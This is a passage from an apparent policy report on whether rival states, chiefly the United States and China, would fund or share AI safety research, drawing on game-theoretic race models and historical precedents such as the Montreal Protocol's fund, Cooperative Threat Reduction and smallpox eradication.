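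Sharing tests for dangerous skills can also help a rival improve its models. To find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, a tester has to draw out its best performance, which researchers call elicitation. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This greatly improved results on many tasks, and the standing instructions of some newer models now include it. A country that shares its elicitation techniques may therefore show a rival how to get better performance from the rival's own models. A good test of a dangerous skill also gives anyone who wants to build a system with that skill a way to measure progress.

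This overlap weakens the claim that safety research is a pure public good. A country can use a published method without using it up, but that use may harm the country that funded the research. Suppose a method is worth 6 to the state that funds it, and a further 4 if the rival's models also become safer. If publishing it also makes the rival's models more capable, and this harms the funder by 7, the funder's gain falls from 6 to 3. The funder will therefore still pay for the research but keep the results secret.

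Blomquist and colleagues argue that safety itself remains a public good, even though the overlap compromises that status for particular measures. Everybody would still benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe, even if some of the methods for reducing it were secret. They also point out that some safety measures require advanced AI. A leading country might be unable to share such a measure without also sharing the capability.

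### When the rival gains more

A state may even refuse a deal that would make it better off. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1979 that insecure states ask which of them will gain more from cooperation, because a partner could later use its larger gain against them. Joseph Grieco expressed this idea, known as relative gains, as a formula in 1988. If a state gains V from a deal and its partner gains W, the state values the deal at

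V − k(W − V),

where k measures how much it minds the partner gaining more.

Suppose a joint safety project would bring the leading AI power 4 and its rival 10, because the rival has more to learn. With k at 0.5, the leader values the project at 4 − 3 = 1 and accepts. With k at 1, it values the project at 4 − 6 = −2 and refuses, although it would gain 4. If the rival paid the leader 1, the leader would gain 5 and the rival 9, and the leader would accept even with k at 1. But under three of the six cost-sharing rules described earlier, the United States would pay more than China, which would make the problem worse.

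Other scholars think concern about relative gains is less common than Waltz suggested. Duncan Snidal showed in 1991 that it matters less when many states are involved, since a state that refuses a deal may fall behind those that accept it. Robert Powell argued in the same year that the concern depends on whether the partner could profitably use force. Close allies therefore have little to fear from each other's gains. For example, the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024.

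### The American and Chinese positions

After his September 2026 summit with Xi, President Trump gave a relative-gains argument for not going much beyond a hotline for AI incidents. "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot," he told reporters, according to The Irish Times. He added that a country in the lead does not "open it up".

The Trump administration also opposes international control of AI more broadly, regardless of what a rival would gain. Trump had told the UN General Assembly a few days earlier that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" over AI, and Kratsios then told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

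At the same Security Council meeting, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for countries to "form a consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". This also fits the theory, because a country that is behind has more to learn from shared work and less to protect. But Fu could make this call without revealing any Chinese research or promising any money.

Fu also criticised "exclusive small circles" in technology, referring to Pax Silica, an American-led group on supply chains. Seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025, according to Australia's Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). The group also produced the San Francisco Declaration, whose text appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). Ten countries signed it first, and News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply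 chains* (2026) reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later.

The signatories reaffirmed their cooperation in protecting sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". They count knowledge as a sensitive technology, alongside goods, software and materials, so a safety method that also improved a model might qualify. The preamble does not name China, and according to VOA, the State Department said when it launched Pax Silica that the group was not meant to isolate any country. China's foreign ministry still objected to closed groupings in its response to the new declaration. Members of such a group can fund safety work together more easily than rivals can, but their cooperation may make China more suspicious of any fund they lead.

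### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

Sharing safety knowledge with a rival could also increase the danger to everyone. In a preliminary draft, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) show how this could happen in a model of two states racing to be the first to use a powerful technology.

Each state has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3. The leader starts at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. In every round, each state either waits or tries to use the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build. At level 2, it can instead use a weaker version that it understands better and is less likely to cause a disaster. A state that does not win or cause a disaster may learn enough to move up a level before the next round. At level 3, it has mastered the technology and can win without risk.

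A disaster gives both states a payoff of −1. Winning the race gives a state 0, and losing gives it −e, where e is what Stafford and colleagues call enmity. They assume that e is less than 1, so both states would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

The table uses the settings from their low-enmity example. In it, e is 0.3, the weaker version has a 5% risk of disaster, and each state has a 25% chance per round of moving up a level. The first column gives the risk of disaster each time a state uses its most powerful version, and the last column follows from the model's rules. When more than one pattern of behaviour is stable, the model uses the least dangerous one.

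| Risk per attempt | Leader while ahead | Laggard while behind | Both states if the laggard catches up | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | Waits | Waits | Use the weaker version | 3.7% |
| 18% | Uses the weaker version | Waits | Use the most powerful version | 9.4% |
| 16% | Uses its most powerful version | Uses its most powerful version | Use the most powerful version | 17% |
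| 6% | Uses its most powerful version | Uses its most powerful version | Use the most powerful version | 6.4% |

If researchers reduce the risk from an attempt from 22% to 16% and share the method with both states, the chance of disaster rises from 3.7% to 17%. The technology is safer, but both states now use it before they have mastered it. Economists call this risk compensation, as when a driver speeds up after fitting better brakes. The leader stops waiting first. At 18% the laggard still waits, but the leader gambles because it knows that both would gamble if the laggard caught up. At 16% the laggard gambles too. Even if the risk falls to 6%, disaster is still more likely than it was at 22%.

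More enmity reverses this result. With e at 0.6, both states already use their most powerful versions when the risk is 22%, and the chance of disaster is about 24%. Reducing the risk to 16% cannot make them any more reckless, so the chance of disaster falls to 17%. In this model, sharing safety research therefore does the most good between bitter rivals, although they are the least likely to do it.

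A large enough safety improvement also helps no matter how hostile the rivals are to each other. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes hold back a small advance until they can share a larger one, or work on making the weaker version safer so that states have more reason to choose it.

Separately, helping a laggard catch up can make the race safer or more dangerous. If enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to give it a chance of winning, it gambles while it is behind. Catching up then reduces the danger, because the laggard can get the same performance from a version it understands better. If enmity is low or the laggard has little chance, it waits while it is behind, and catching up makes the race more dangerous. A leader that shares general technical knowledge could therefore reduce both the risk of disaster and its own chance of winning.

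Nobody knows which of the model's parameter values describe the United States and China. The model also assumes that each state can see how much the other knows, and that safety research makes the technology safer without making it more powerful. If the research did both, states might have even more reason to hurry. These results show that sharing safety knowledge can backfire, but they don't show how often it would.

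### Which research rivals could share

The risks of sharing depend on the kind of research. For each of four research areas, Bucknall and colleagues asked whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more, expose secrets, or give a partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

| Area | Main risks | Ways to reduce them | Judgement |
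|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Exposing details of hardware; a hidden flaw that lets a cheat pass | Develop the tools in public and reward people who find flaws | Easier |
| Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident | A country bending the standard in its own favour | Keep to what both sides already know | Easier |
| Shared infrastructure, such as a research cluster | Harmful use of the chips; tampering | Build checks into the shared machines | Harder |
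| Evaluations | Revealing elicitation techniques or national secrets | Test for biased or false answers, not weapons skills | Harder |

Bucknall and colleagues do not rank the areas within each pair or advise against work on the harder two. They base their judgements on reasoning and examples, and do not compare the benefits of work in each area. Joint tests of models' ability to help with biological weapons might be worth more than another protocol, though they would be harder to arrange.

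The areas also differ in cost. Agreeing on a definition of an AI incident takes some meetings and experts' time, whereas a shared cluster for research on large models could cost a great deal. Rivals may therefore find it easiest to cooperate where they need the least money. The main exception is verification research, which is one of the two areas where cooperation is easier but needs laboratories and equipment. It is also the research the MIRI draft would have parties support. The United States and the Soviet Union did similar work in 1988, when their scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare ways of checking a limit on such tests.

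Governments could also avoid some of these risks by funding research separately. Two rivals might agree on a list of safety problems, pay their own laboratories to work on them, and share only the results they considered harmless. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers already collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other two countries, and that some of this work concerns safety.

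### Locks on nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s, the United States shared the basic design of a nuclear safety device with the Soviet Union, while the two were preparing for war with each other. The device, called a permissive action link, is a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without a secret code. The United States benefited if Soviet weapons had these locks too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities.

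Bucknall and colleagues, drawing on research by Jeffrey Ding, attribute this cooperation to the clear benefit for both sides and the simplicity of the early locks. American officials could explain how a lock worked without revealing how to build a better bomb. The locks also didn't make warheads more powerful, so the Soviet Union gained safety but little it could use against the United States.

Some AI safety work might pass the same test. Rivals could agree on standards for protecting a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) without revealing the weights or the details of their own security. Both would benefit if terrorists could not steal the weights. Training methods that make a model more obedient are less likely to pass, because they can also make it more useful to an army.

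The locks are also weak evidence that rivals will pay for each other's safety, because explaining a design costs almost nothing and the Soviet Union still had to build and install its own locks. AI safety methods may be harder to explain briefly, and a rival might need help from their developers to make them work on a different model.

### Whether a limit is easier to accept

Rivalry can also prevent a prohibition that would benefit both sides. In the high-enmity race, with a 22% risk of disaster per attempt and no agreement, the leader wins about 75% of the time, the laggard wins less than 2%, and the remaining races end in disaster. If both states keep a promise not to use the technology until they have mastered it, there are no disasters, and the leader wins 79% of the time and the laggard 21%.

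Both states do better under the ban, but the laggard's gain is nearly twice as large because it gets time to catch up. By Grieco's formula, the leader would refuse if k were above about 1.2. A real limit on training could have a similar effect. If that limit were set just above the most powerful model in existence, the leader would have to stop almost immediately, while its rival could keep training larger models until it reached the limit too.

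A limit on training has two advantages over shared research. The leading country doesn't have to teach its rival anything, although inspectors might still learn some secrets. It can also resume training if the agreement fails, whereas it can't take back a method it has explained. A cautious government might therefore prefer a limit to a joint laboratory. But these advantages are not a reason to prefer a limit over a duty to fund safety research at home, which would not require the country to give up its lead or share the results.

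*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing. But when the rewards of being ahead are high, it can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is within a middle range. The leader would also have to share some of its knowledge, which Trump has said he does not want to do.

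Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, expects the same rivalry to prevent limits on increasingly capable systems. He argues in The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems* that competitors keep both companies and countries from slowing down. He considers warnings about serious incidents the most feasible form of cooperation, followed by common methods for testing models and identity checks for people who use the most dangerous ones. None of these would stop the US or China from training a more powerful model, or require either to pay for the other's safety research.

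## Where states have accepted duties to pay

Governments have paid for one another's safety before, even when they were rivals. Richer countries must contribute to a fund that helps poorer ones protect the ozone layer. The United States paid to dismantle Soviet weapons, several countries shared the cost of eradicating smallpox, and members of arms-control bodies pay yearly dues for inspections. By contrast, the members of the World Health Organization's 2025 Pandemic Agreement have yet to agree on what they owe each other.

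### Why China and India asked for money

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals that manufacturers put in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In June 1990 its members met in London to tighten the limits. Mostafa Tolba, head of the UN's environment programme, told them that the 60 parties accounted for over 90% of the world's production and consumption of these chemicals, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). But about a hundred UN members were outside the treaty, and two of them, China and India, had more than a third of the world's people.

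China and India used few CFCs in 1990, but hundreds of millions of their citizens did not yet own a refrigerator. If every member of the Montreal Protocol had stopped using CFCs and use outside the treaty had grown tenfold, the world could still have consumed nearly as much as before. Both countries could therefore ask for something in return for joining.

They also thought the original terms were unfair, because rich countries had done most of the damage and Western companies held the patents on substitutes. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that manufacturers did not want to give new competitors the results of expensive research, while developing countries wanted to make the substitutes themselves rather than keep buying them from the West.

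Countries at the London meeting agreed to create the Multilateral Fund and promised to transfer technology on fair terms. The treaty already gave developing countries ten extra years to meet its limits. The fund would have up to $240 million for its first three years, a quarter of it from the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990). A third of the $240 million depended on more countries joining. Britain offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers became parties. The Chinese and Indian delegates said they would recommend the amended treaty to their governments. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

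The donors were wary of creating a precedent. One major contributor, which the Ozone Secretariat's report does not name, accepted the fund on condition that it created no new bureaucracy and did not serve as a model for other negotiations.

### How the fund calculates a grant

*Article 10* of the treaty, published by the Ozone Secretariat, requires richer parties to finance the fund according to the UN scale of assessments, which reflects their ability to pay. Some delegations in London had wanted to divide the cost by responsibility, measured by each country's past consumption of the chemicals. The money must be additional to other aid, and the fund must meet "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance. Incremental costs are those a country would not have had without the treaty.

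Suppose a refrigerator factory has to stop using CFCs. New machinery costs $1.2 million, retraining costs $100,000, and the substitute chemicals add $150,000 a year during a two-year transition, for a total of $1.6 million. The new machines save $50,000 a year in electricity over the same period, which lowers the cost to $1.5 million. If another international fund pays $200,000, the Multilateral Fund's share is $1.3 million. The Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs* also favours the most cost-effective option, so the factory can't choose a more expensive conversion and charge the difference to the donors.

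The word "agreed" allows for bargaining. India Environment Portal's *To fix the hole* reports that India accepted $82 million to end its production of 23,000 tonnes of CFCs, while China received $150 million for 50,000 tonnes. India therefore got about $3,600 per tonne and China $3,000. The fund paid India over roughly a decade, so it could check progress before each new instalment.

Neither donors nor recipients can control the fund by outvoting the other group. If the parties cannot reach consensus on a financial decision, adopting it requires two thirds of all votes cast, including a majority of each group. In practice they have relied on consensus. The Ozone Secretariat reports that at a preparatory meeting in 2026, when two candidates were competing for a committee seat, an official warned that a vote would mean the parties had failed to reach consensus for the first time in the treaty's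 40-year history.

### Money, deadlines and trade restrictions

The fund worked alongside two other measures. Manufacturers knew from the phase-out schedule when their market would disappear, so they had a reason to invest in substitutes. The fund reduced the cost of joining, and the trade restrictions on non-members mentioned earlier made it more expensive to stay out.

The treaty also linked the two groups' duties. Under the London amendments, developing countries' ability to comply depends on the promised money and technology. If these don't arrive, a developing country can notify the other parties that it cannot comply, and they must discuss the problem before starting proceedings against it. A donor that refuses to pay therefore endangers the restrictions it wanted.

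States that accepted a duty to pay into the Montreal Protocol's ozone fund did not always pay on time. By the Copenhagen meeting of 1992, France, Britain, Italy and the Netherlands were behind on their contributions for the fund's first two years and reluctant to pledge more, according to Down To Earth's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines*. Russia paid nothing for many years. The fund survived because most of the other large donors kept paying.

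Countries have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. This was not all due to the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, since substitutes became cheaper and rich countries had strong reasons to act anyway. The fund's grants also did not prevent all cheating, so compliance still had to be checked. The fund had already paid China to close its CFC industry when, in 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012. They later traced around half of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery.

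Since 2016 the parties have also been reducing hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs but warm the climate. World production of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). The fund has approved $174.5 million for the first stage of this work in 91 countries, averaging about $1.9 million each.

In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the treaty's fund for 2027–2029, the Ozone Secretariat reports, down from the $965 million that KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) gives for the previous three years. Only $360 million of it is new, and the rest is unspent money carried over. The treaty's expert panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding*,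 so the agreed sum covers between 41% and 57% of it. Some of the cut may be reasonable, since the fund had $335 million left over. But even under this treaty, which obliges states to pay, the parties negotiate the amount every three years.

### Paying a former enemy to disarm

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it had close to 30,000 nuclear weapons, and the long-range ones were in what became four countries. Two American senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, feared that the new governments would lose control of them. After a $1 billion proposal that combined weapons work with humanitarian aid failed in Congress, Nunn and Lugar persuaded Congress to let the president spend up to $400 million of the existing defence budget, mainly on securing and destroying weapons.

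The programme, later called Cooperative Threat Reduction, spent roughly $400 million a year, for a total of more than $8 billion by 2013, when its original agreement with Russia expired. By then it had helped deactivate about 7,600 strategic warheads and destroy more than 900 intercontinental missiles and 150 bombers. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all their nuclear warheads to Russia by the end of 1996.

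Members of Congress could defend these payments to voters because many of the missiles had been aimed at American cities. The payments also made up less than 0.2% of the defence budget in a typical year of the 1990s. Most of the money bought equipment and services, often from American companies, so Moscow received machines for cutting up missiles rather than cash.

Opponents argued that Russia could use the money it saved on dismantling to build new weapons. Congress required the president to certify each year that the recipients were meeting certain conditions, and for two years it refused to fund construction of a plant to destroy Russian chemical weapons. Specifying exactly what the money would build did not guarantee a useful result. The United States spent nearly $100 million on a plant to dispose of rocket fuel, then learned that Russia had used the fuel to launch satellites.

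This case is weaker evidence for a duty to pay than the ozone fund is. The United States chose to spend the money and could stop, since its agreements left the funding to Congress. If Congress paid less, no institution penalised it, but the missiles stayed in their silos for longer. Russia would have scrapped some ageing weapons without help, because it had agreed to large cuts in the 1991 START treaty, but the programme probably made this happen sooner and more safely.

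Russia was also an unusual rival in the 1990s. Its economy had collapsed, so the United States had little reason to worry that a grant would let it catch up. That changed as Russia recovered. In 2012, Russia declined to renew the original agreement, partly because it no longer wanted to be treated as a recipient of aid.

### The savings from ending smallpox

Rich countries had eliminated smallpox at home by the time the World Health Organization (WHO) began its intensified campaign in 1967, but they kept vaccinating children and checking visitors' vaccination certificates because travellers could bring the disease back. The United States alone spent an estimated $150 million a year on these measures.

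The smallpox eradication campaign cost about $300 million over thirteen years. The countries where the disease was still spreading paid about two thirds, mostly through their own health services, and outside donors paid about $98 million. Some of the outside money was compulsory because it came from the WHO's regular budget, which members finance through assessed contributions. In 1966 they voted, by a margin of only two, to include about $2.4 million a year for the campaign in that budget. The rest of the outside support was voluntary and included more than a billion doses of vaccine from the Soviet Union.

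After the last natural case of smallpox in 1977, rich countries could stop vaccinating, which saved them about $350 million a year. They recovered the entire $98 million outside contribution in less than four months. The United States could have paid the whole amount itself and saved more than it spent within a year, so it is a clear example of the "privileged" member that Olson described.

Ethiopia and Somalia were among the last countries with smallpox, and neither could afford to eliminate it alone. Eradication would fail if any country still had the disease, so paying for vaccination there also protected people in donor countries. A donor could withhold voluntary contributions without losing its vote in the World Health Assembly, but it risked having to vaccinate its own population indefinitely.

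### Bans that come with a bill

Some arms-control treaties combine a prohibition with a compulsory payment for inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. More than a third of its regular budget, which is a little over €400 million a year, goes to inspections and related work. Members must pay into the regular budget under an agreed scale, but contributions to the fund that helps poorer countries use nuclear technology, for example in medicine and farming, are voluntary.

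The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, costs its members about €80 million a year. Their shares are close to the UN scale of assessments, so the largest contributor pays less than €20 million and the smallest less than €1,000. A member that owes two years' dues loses its vote, as at the UN.

The dues are small compared with what the same treaty required some members to spend at home. Each country that declared chemical weapons had to destroy them at its own expense, so the ban created one of the largest duties to pay in the history of arms control. The United States spent about $40 billion and finished in July 2023, eleven years after its final deadline, destroying the last of the world's declared stockpiles. The treaty did not cause all of that spending, because the United States had already decided to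 destroy most of its stockpile before it joined.

Paying for inspectors does not guarantee compliance. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared its weapons, but the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons later found that Syrian forces had continued to use chemical weapons. The organisation's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

States pay for the body that monitors nuclear tests even though its treaty has never taken effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023. States that signed the treaty still owe dues to a preparatory commission, which spends about $130 million a year, mostly on a worldwide network of sensors. The network detected all six of North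 Korea's nuclear tests. Members receive its data and use it for tsunami warnings as well as to monitor one another.

### The pandemic treaty's missing annex

The WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after the United States announced that it was leaving the organisation. The treaty requires governments to maintain or increase their spending on preparedness as needed, within their means, and to help raise money for developing countries. It creates a mechanism to coordinate funding but does not set a total amount or each country's share.

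The agreement's more valuable promise is in its system for sharing pathogens and benefits. Countries would quickly share samples of dangerous viruses and their genetic sequences. In return, participating manufacturers would give the WHO access to a target of 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce during a pandemic. They would donate at least half of that and offer the rest at affordable prices. Companies would supply most of the goods under contracts with the WHO, so governments would owe less than it first appears.

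Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until an annex setting out how the system works is finished (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*). Negotiators missed their May 2026 target. In September they were still discussing which pathogens the system would cover, which laboratories and databases would take part, and whom its advisory group would report to, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026), published by the advocacy group Third World Network. Another two weeks of talks ended on 13 November without a final text. Members now aim to have one ready for the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

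Until countries ratify the agreement and it takes effect, nobody owes anything under it, and a government that gives nothing faces no consequences.

### What the cases have in common

The successful cases usually met four conditions. Payers could estimate or limit the cost, the money had a clearly defined use, the payers gained directly, and the recipient could have prevented success if it were not paid.

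| Case | Cost known or limited | Use defined | Payer gains directly | Recipient could block success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone fund | Yes, in three-year budgets | Yes, listed costs | Yes, less radiation at home | Yes, by staying out and expanding production |
| Threat reduction | Yearly limit, but no agreed total | Yes, named weapons and sites | Yes, fewer missiles and less risk of theft | Yes, by keeping the weapons |
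| Smallpox | Roughly; the final cost was higher than planned | Yes, ending one disease | Yes, no more vaccination | Yes, even without meaning to |
| Arms inspectors | Yes, in yearly or two-year budgets | Yes, inspection and monitoring | Yes, information about rivals | No; inspected states could, but the inspectors receive the money |
| Pandemic Agreement | No | Partly | Yes, earlier warning | Partly, by withholding samples |

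The pandemic treaty differs most from the others on cost, which nobody can know in advance. A donation of 10% of a company's doses would be worth $250 million if it produced 500 million doses worth $5 each, but $10 billion if it produced 5 billion doses worth $20 each. A government would also have to let companies send vaccines abroad while its own citizens were waiting for them, whereas the ozone fund's donors never had to give up something they urgently needed.

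An earlier agreement on influenza supports this explanation. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu because it expected companies to turn them into vaccines it could not afford. In 2011 the WHO's members agreed on a framework for pandemic influenza, under which manufacturers together contribute about $28 million a year towards preparedness. The framework also contains promises to supply vaccines in a pandemic, so its members accepted some uncertainty, but they started with a sum that companies could budget for.

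The cases also differ in how specifically the use of the money is defined, though this difference is less clear. Vaccines for poorer countries are specific enough, but "preparedness" could mean anything from a laboratory to a hospital roof. The payer's direct gain doesn't explain the difference, because rich countries benefit from early warning of a pandemic and still haven't settled the terms. A country's power to block success is harder to judge. It can withhold a virus sample, but the same virus may soon turn up in a neighbouring country that does share samples. A government facing an outbreak also needs foreign help quickly, whereas China and India could wait longer in 1990.

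The pandemic negotiations may also be slow for reasons unrelated to these conditions. Governments still resent how others behaved during Covid-19, and the agreement is only eighteen months old. The Montreal Protocol had no fund for its first three years. If the annex is ready in May 2027, the contrast will look much weaker.

The four successful cases cannot prove that the conditions cause states to pay, because they were chosen on the basis that states paid. A fair test would need cases that met the conditions and failed. The fuel oil for North Korea is one candidate. It met every condition except a predictable cost, although the dispute that ended the deal was about uranium. The polio campaign is another candidate. It had a clear target and the same promise of savings as the smallpox campaign, but it missed its 2000 deadline and has cost many billions of dollars since. With so few cases,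 a different choice of examples could easily produce a different list of conditions.

### Which conditions AI safety meets

AI safety partly meets the condition that the payer gains directly. The United States and China would both be safer if nobody lost control of a powerful system, and each could suffer from the other's mistakes. But the size of that gain is far more uncertain than the savings from eradicating smallpox, which health ministries could calculate from their own vaccination budgets. Research that also strengthens a rival's models could offset some of the gain.

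Some AI safety measures have more predictable costs and more clearly defined uses for the money than others. An inspectorate for large data centres would resemble the IAEA, with a budget for staff, travel and equipment that members could approve and audit. Moving chips into declared sites would be more like destroying chemical weapons, because each owner or government could bear its own costs, though these might far exceed the first estimate. For research on controlling very capable AI, nobody yet knows what a solution would cost, and researchers disagree about which work counts as progress.

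None of the four successful cases depended mainly on funding research into an unsolved scientific problem. In London in 1990, thirteen governments said they were "convinced of the availability" of better substitutes for CFCs. Smallpox vaccine was more than a century old, and engineers already knew how to cut up missiles. The ozone fund does pay for some research, such as adapting technology to local conditions, but its donors mostly paid to spread methods that already worked. These cases suggest that states should find it easier to fund safeguards that other countries can already install than research into new ones.

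Most countries also lack the power to block an AI agreement, because few companies outside the United States and China can train a frontier model. The leading states therefore have less reason to pay poorer ones than ozone donors had to pay China and India. A few smaller states have more influence, such as those that host large data centres or make equipment for chip factories. Others could gain influence if training becomes cheaper or chips spread. A low training limit would give them influence sooner, because smaller clusters could break it.

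China and the United States have the greatest power to block an agreement, and poorer states would expect China to be among the countries that pay. A member of Congress could defend paying a bankrupt Russia to scrap missiles, but would find it much harder to defend paying a far richer China to make its AI industry safer.

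## Ways to combine restrictions with funding for AI safety

A few governments, companies and charities already pool money for AI safety. They all give voluntarily, and none of the money depends on anyone accepting a limit on AI. Researchers have proposed several designs that would make contributions compulsory, make the money conditional on accepting limits, or both.

### The pooled money that exists

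The Alignment Project, a research fund led by Britain's AI Security Institute, started in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million (about $36 million), according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Public bodies in Canada and Australia support it, as do Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, so the fund relies partly on the companies whose models its research is meant to make safer.

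The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applicants from 42 countries for its first Alignment Project grants. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at an average of about £450,000 each. In February it said that the next round would open in the summer. *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. The institute could change its plans because it had no obligation to fund a second round.

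An earlier funding pledge is harder to trace. It was announced in San Francisco in November 2024, when nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. A fact sheet from NIST (2024), the American standards agency, lists "more than $11 million" in commitments for research on the risks of synthetic content, such as AI-generated sexual images and fake voices that fraudsters use to impersonate people.

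| Donor | Pledge | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| United States, through its aid agency USAID | $3.8 million | One year; AI projects in poorer countries, including some research on synthetic content |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million | Academic work |
| South Korea | $1.8 million a year | Four years, $7.2 million in all |
| Australia | $1.4 million a year | Through its national science agency |
| AI Safety Fund | $1 million | Safeguards in AI models |
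| Omidyar Network | $250,000 | For 2025 |

The pledges total $11.3 million counting one year of Korean and Australian funding, or $16.7 million counting all four years of Korean funding. The American share, a third of the smaller total, also covered capacity-building and the deployment of AI abroad, so less than $11.3 million was certain to go to the stated research.

The $3.8 million from the United States may never have arrived. Bloomberg Law's *AI Early Warning for Disease, Famine at Risk in USAID Tear-Down* reported in March 2025 that the Trump administration had cancelled several of USAID's AI programmes. The agency stopped running foreign aid on 1 July, according to the US State Department's *Moving Toward Trade — Not Aid*. Neither source mentions the $3.8 million, and there seems to be no public record of what happened to it.

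In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the network's new focus on testing methods but mentions no new funding.

The third pool, the AI Safety Fund, belongs to the industry. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up with several philanthropists in October 2023, and it has had a little over $10 million. In December 2025 it gave more than $5 million to 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published by the companies' association, the Frontier Model Forum, lists work on AI agents, biological threats and cyberattacks. None of the project titles refers to synthetic content, although the fund had asked for proposals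 on it and had promised $1 million in San Francisco. The Forum now plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined research projects.

The three pools total about $56 million, committed over more than two years. The research organisation Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, or $56 million roughly every four days. The comparison shows how little has been put into shared funds, but it understates total safety spending because it leaves out what companies and national institutes spend on their own safety teams.

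### A third of the research budget

At least one prominent call for prohibitions also included a figure for safety spending. In October 2023, scientists from China and the West met near Oxford for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their statement appears in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley. They asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and government agencies to fund academic and non-profit safety research "in at least the same proportion". They also wanted governments to set red lines, and any system that crossed one to be shut down immediately.

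The same month, three Turing Award winners, a Nobel laureate and other academics asked companies and governments for the same fraction, as Carrier Management (2023) reported. *Science* published a version of their paper in 2024, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as first author.

For a developer that spends nothing on safety, having to devote a third of its combined capability and safety spending to safety works like a 50% tax on capability research. If it spends $3 billion on making its models more capable, it must add $1.5 billion for safety, which is a third of the new $4.5 billion total. If it can't raise its total budget, it must move $1 billion to safety, which cuts its capability research by a third. The rule could therefore slow development without prohibiting anything, but a rich company could double both kinds of spending and still comply.

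Developers would pay most of the cost, and their obligation would grow as the race that makes it necessary intensifies. No money would have to move between countries. The weak point is the definition of safety, because a company could count the training that makes its model follow instructions, which it would do anyway to please customers. The scientists also proposed no penalty for spending too little, and OpenAI's failure to provide the computing power it had promised for safety research suggests that one would be needed. A government that imposed the rule alone would put its own developers at a disadvantage, since foreign developers could read the published results for free.

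In September 2024, participants in the same series of dialogues met in Venice and proposed that some of this money be managed independently of the companies. In a statement in Noema, they asked states, philanthropists, corporations and experts to support several independent Global AI Safety and Verification Funds, which would eventually grow to a third of AI research and development. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), participants wanted a wide range of governments and philanthropists to pay so that the research would be independent and credible. Much of the research would be on ways for states to check a developer's test results, and later one another's claims, without seeing the secrets behind them. Verification is also one of the areas where rivals can most easily cooperate.

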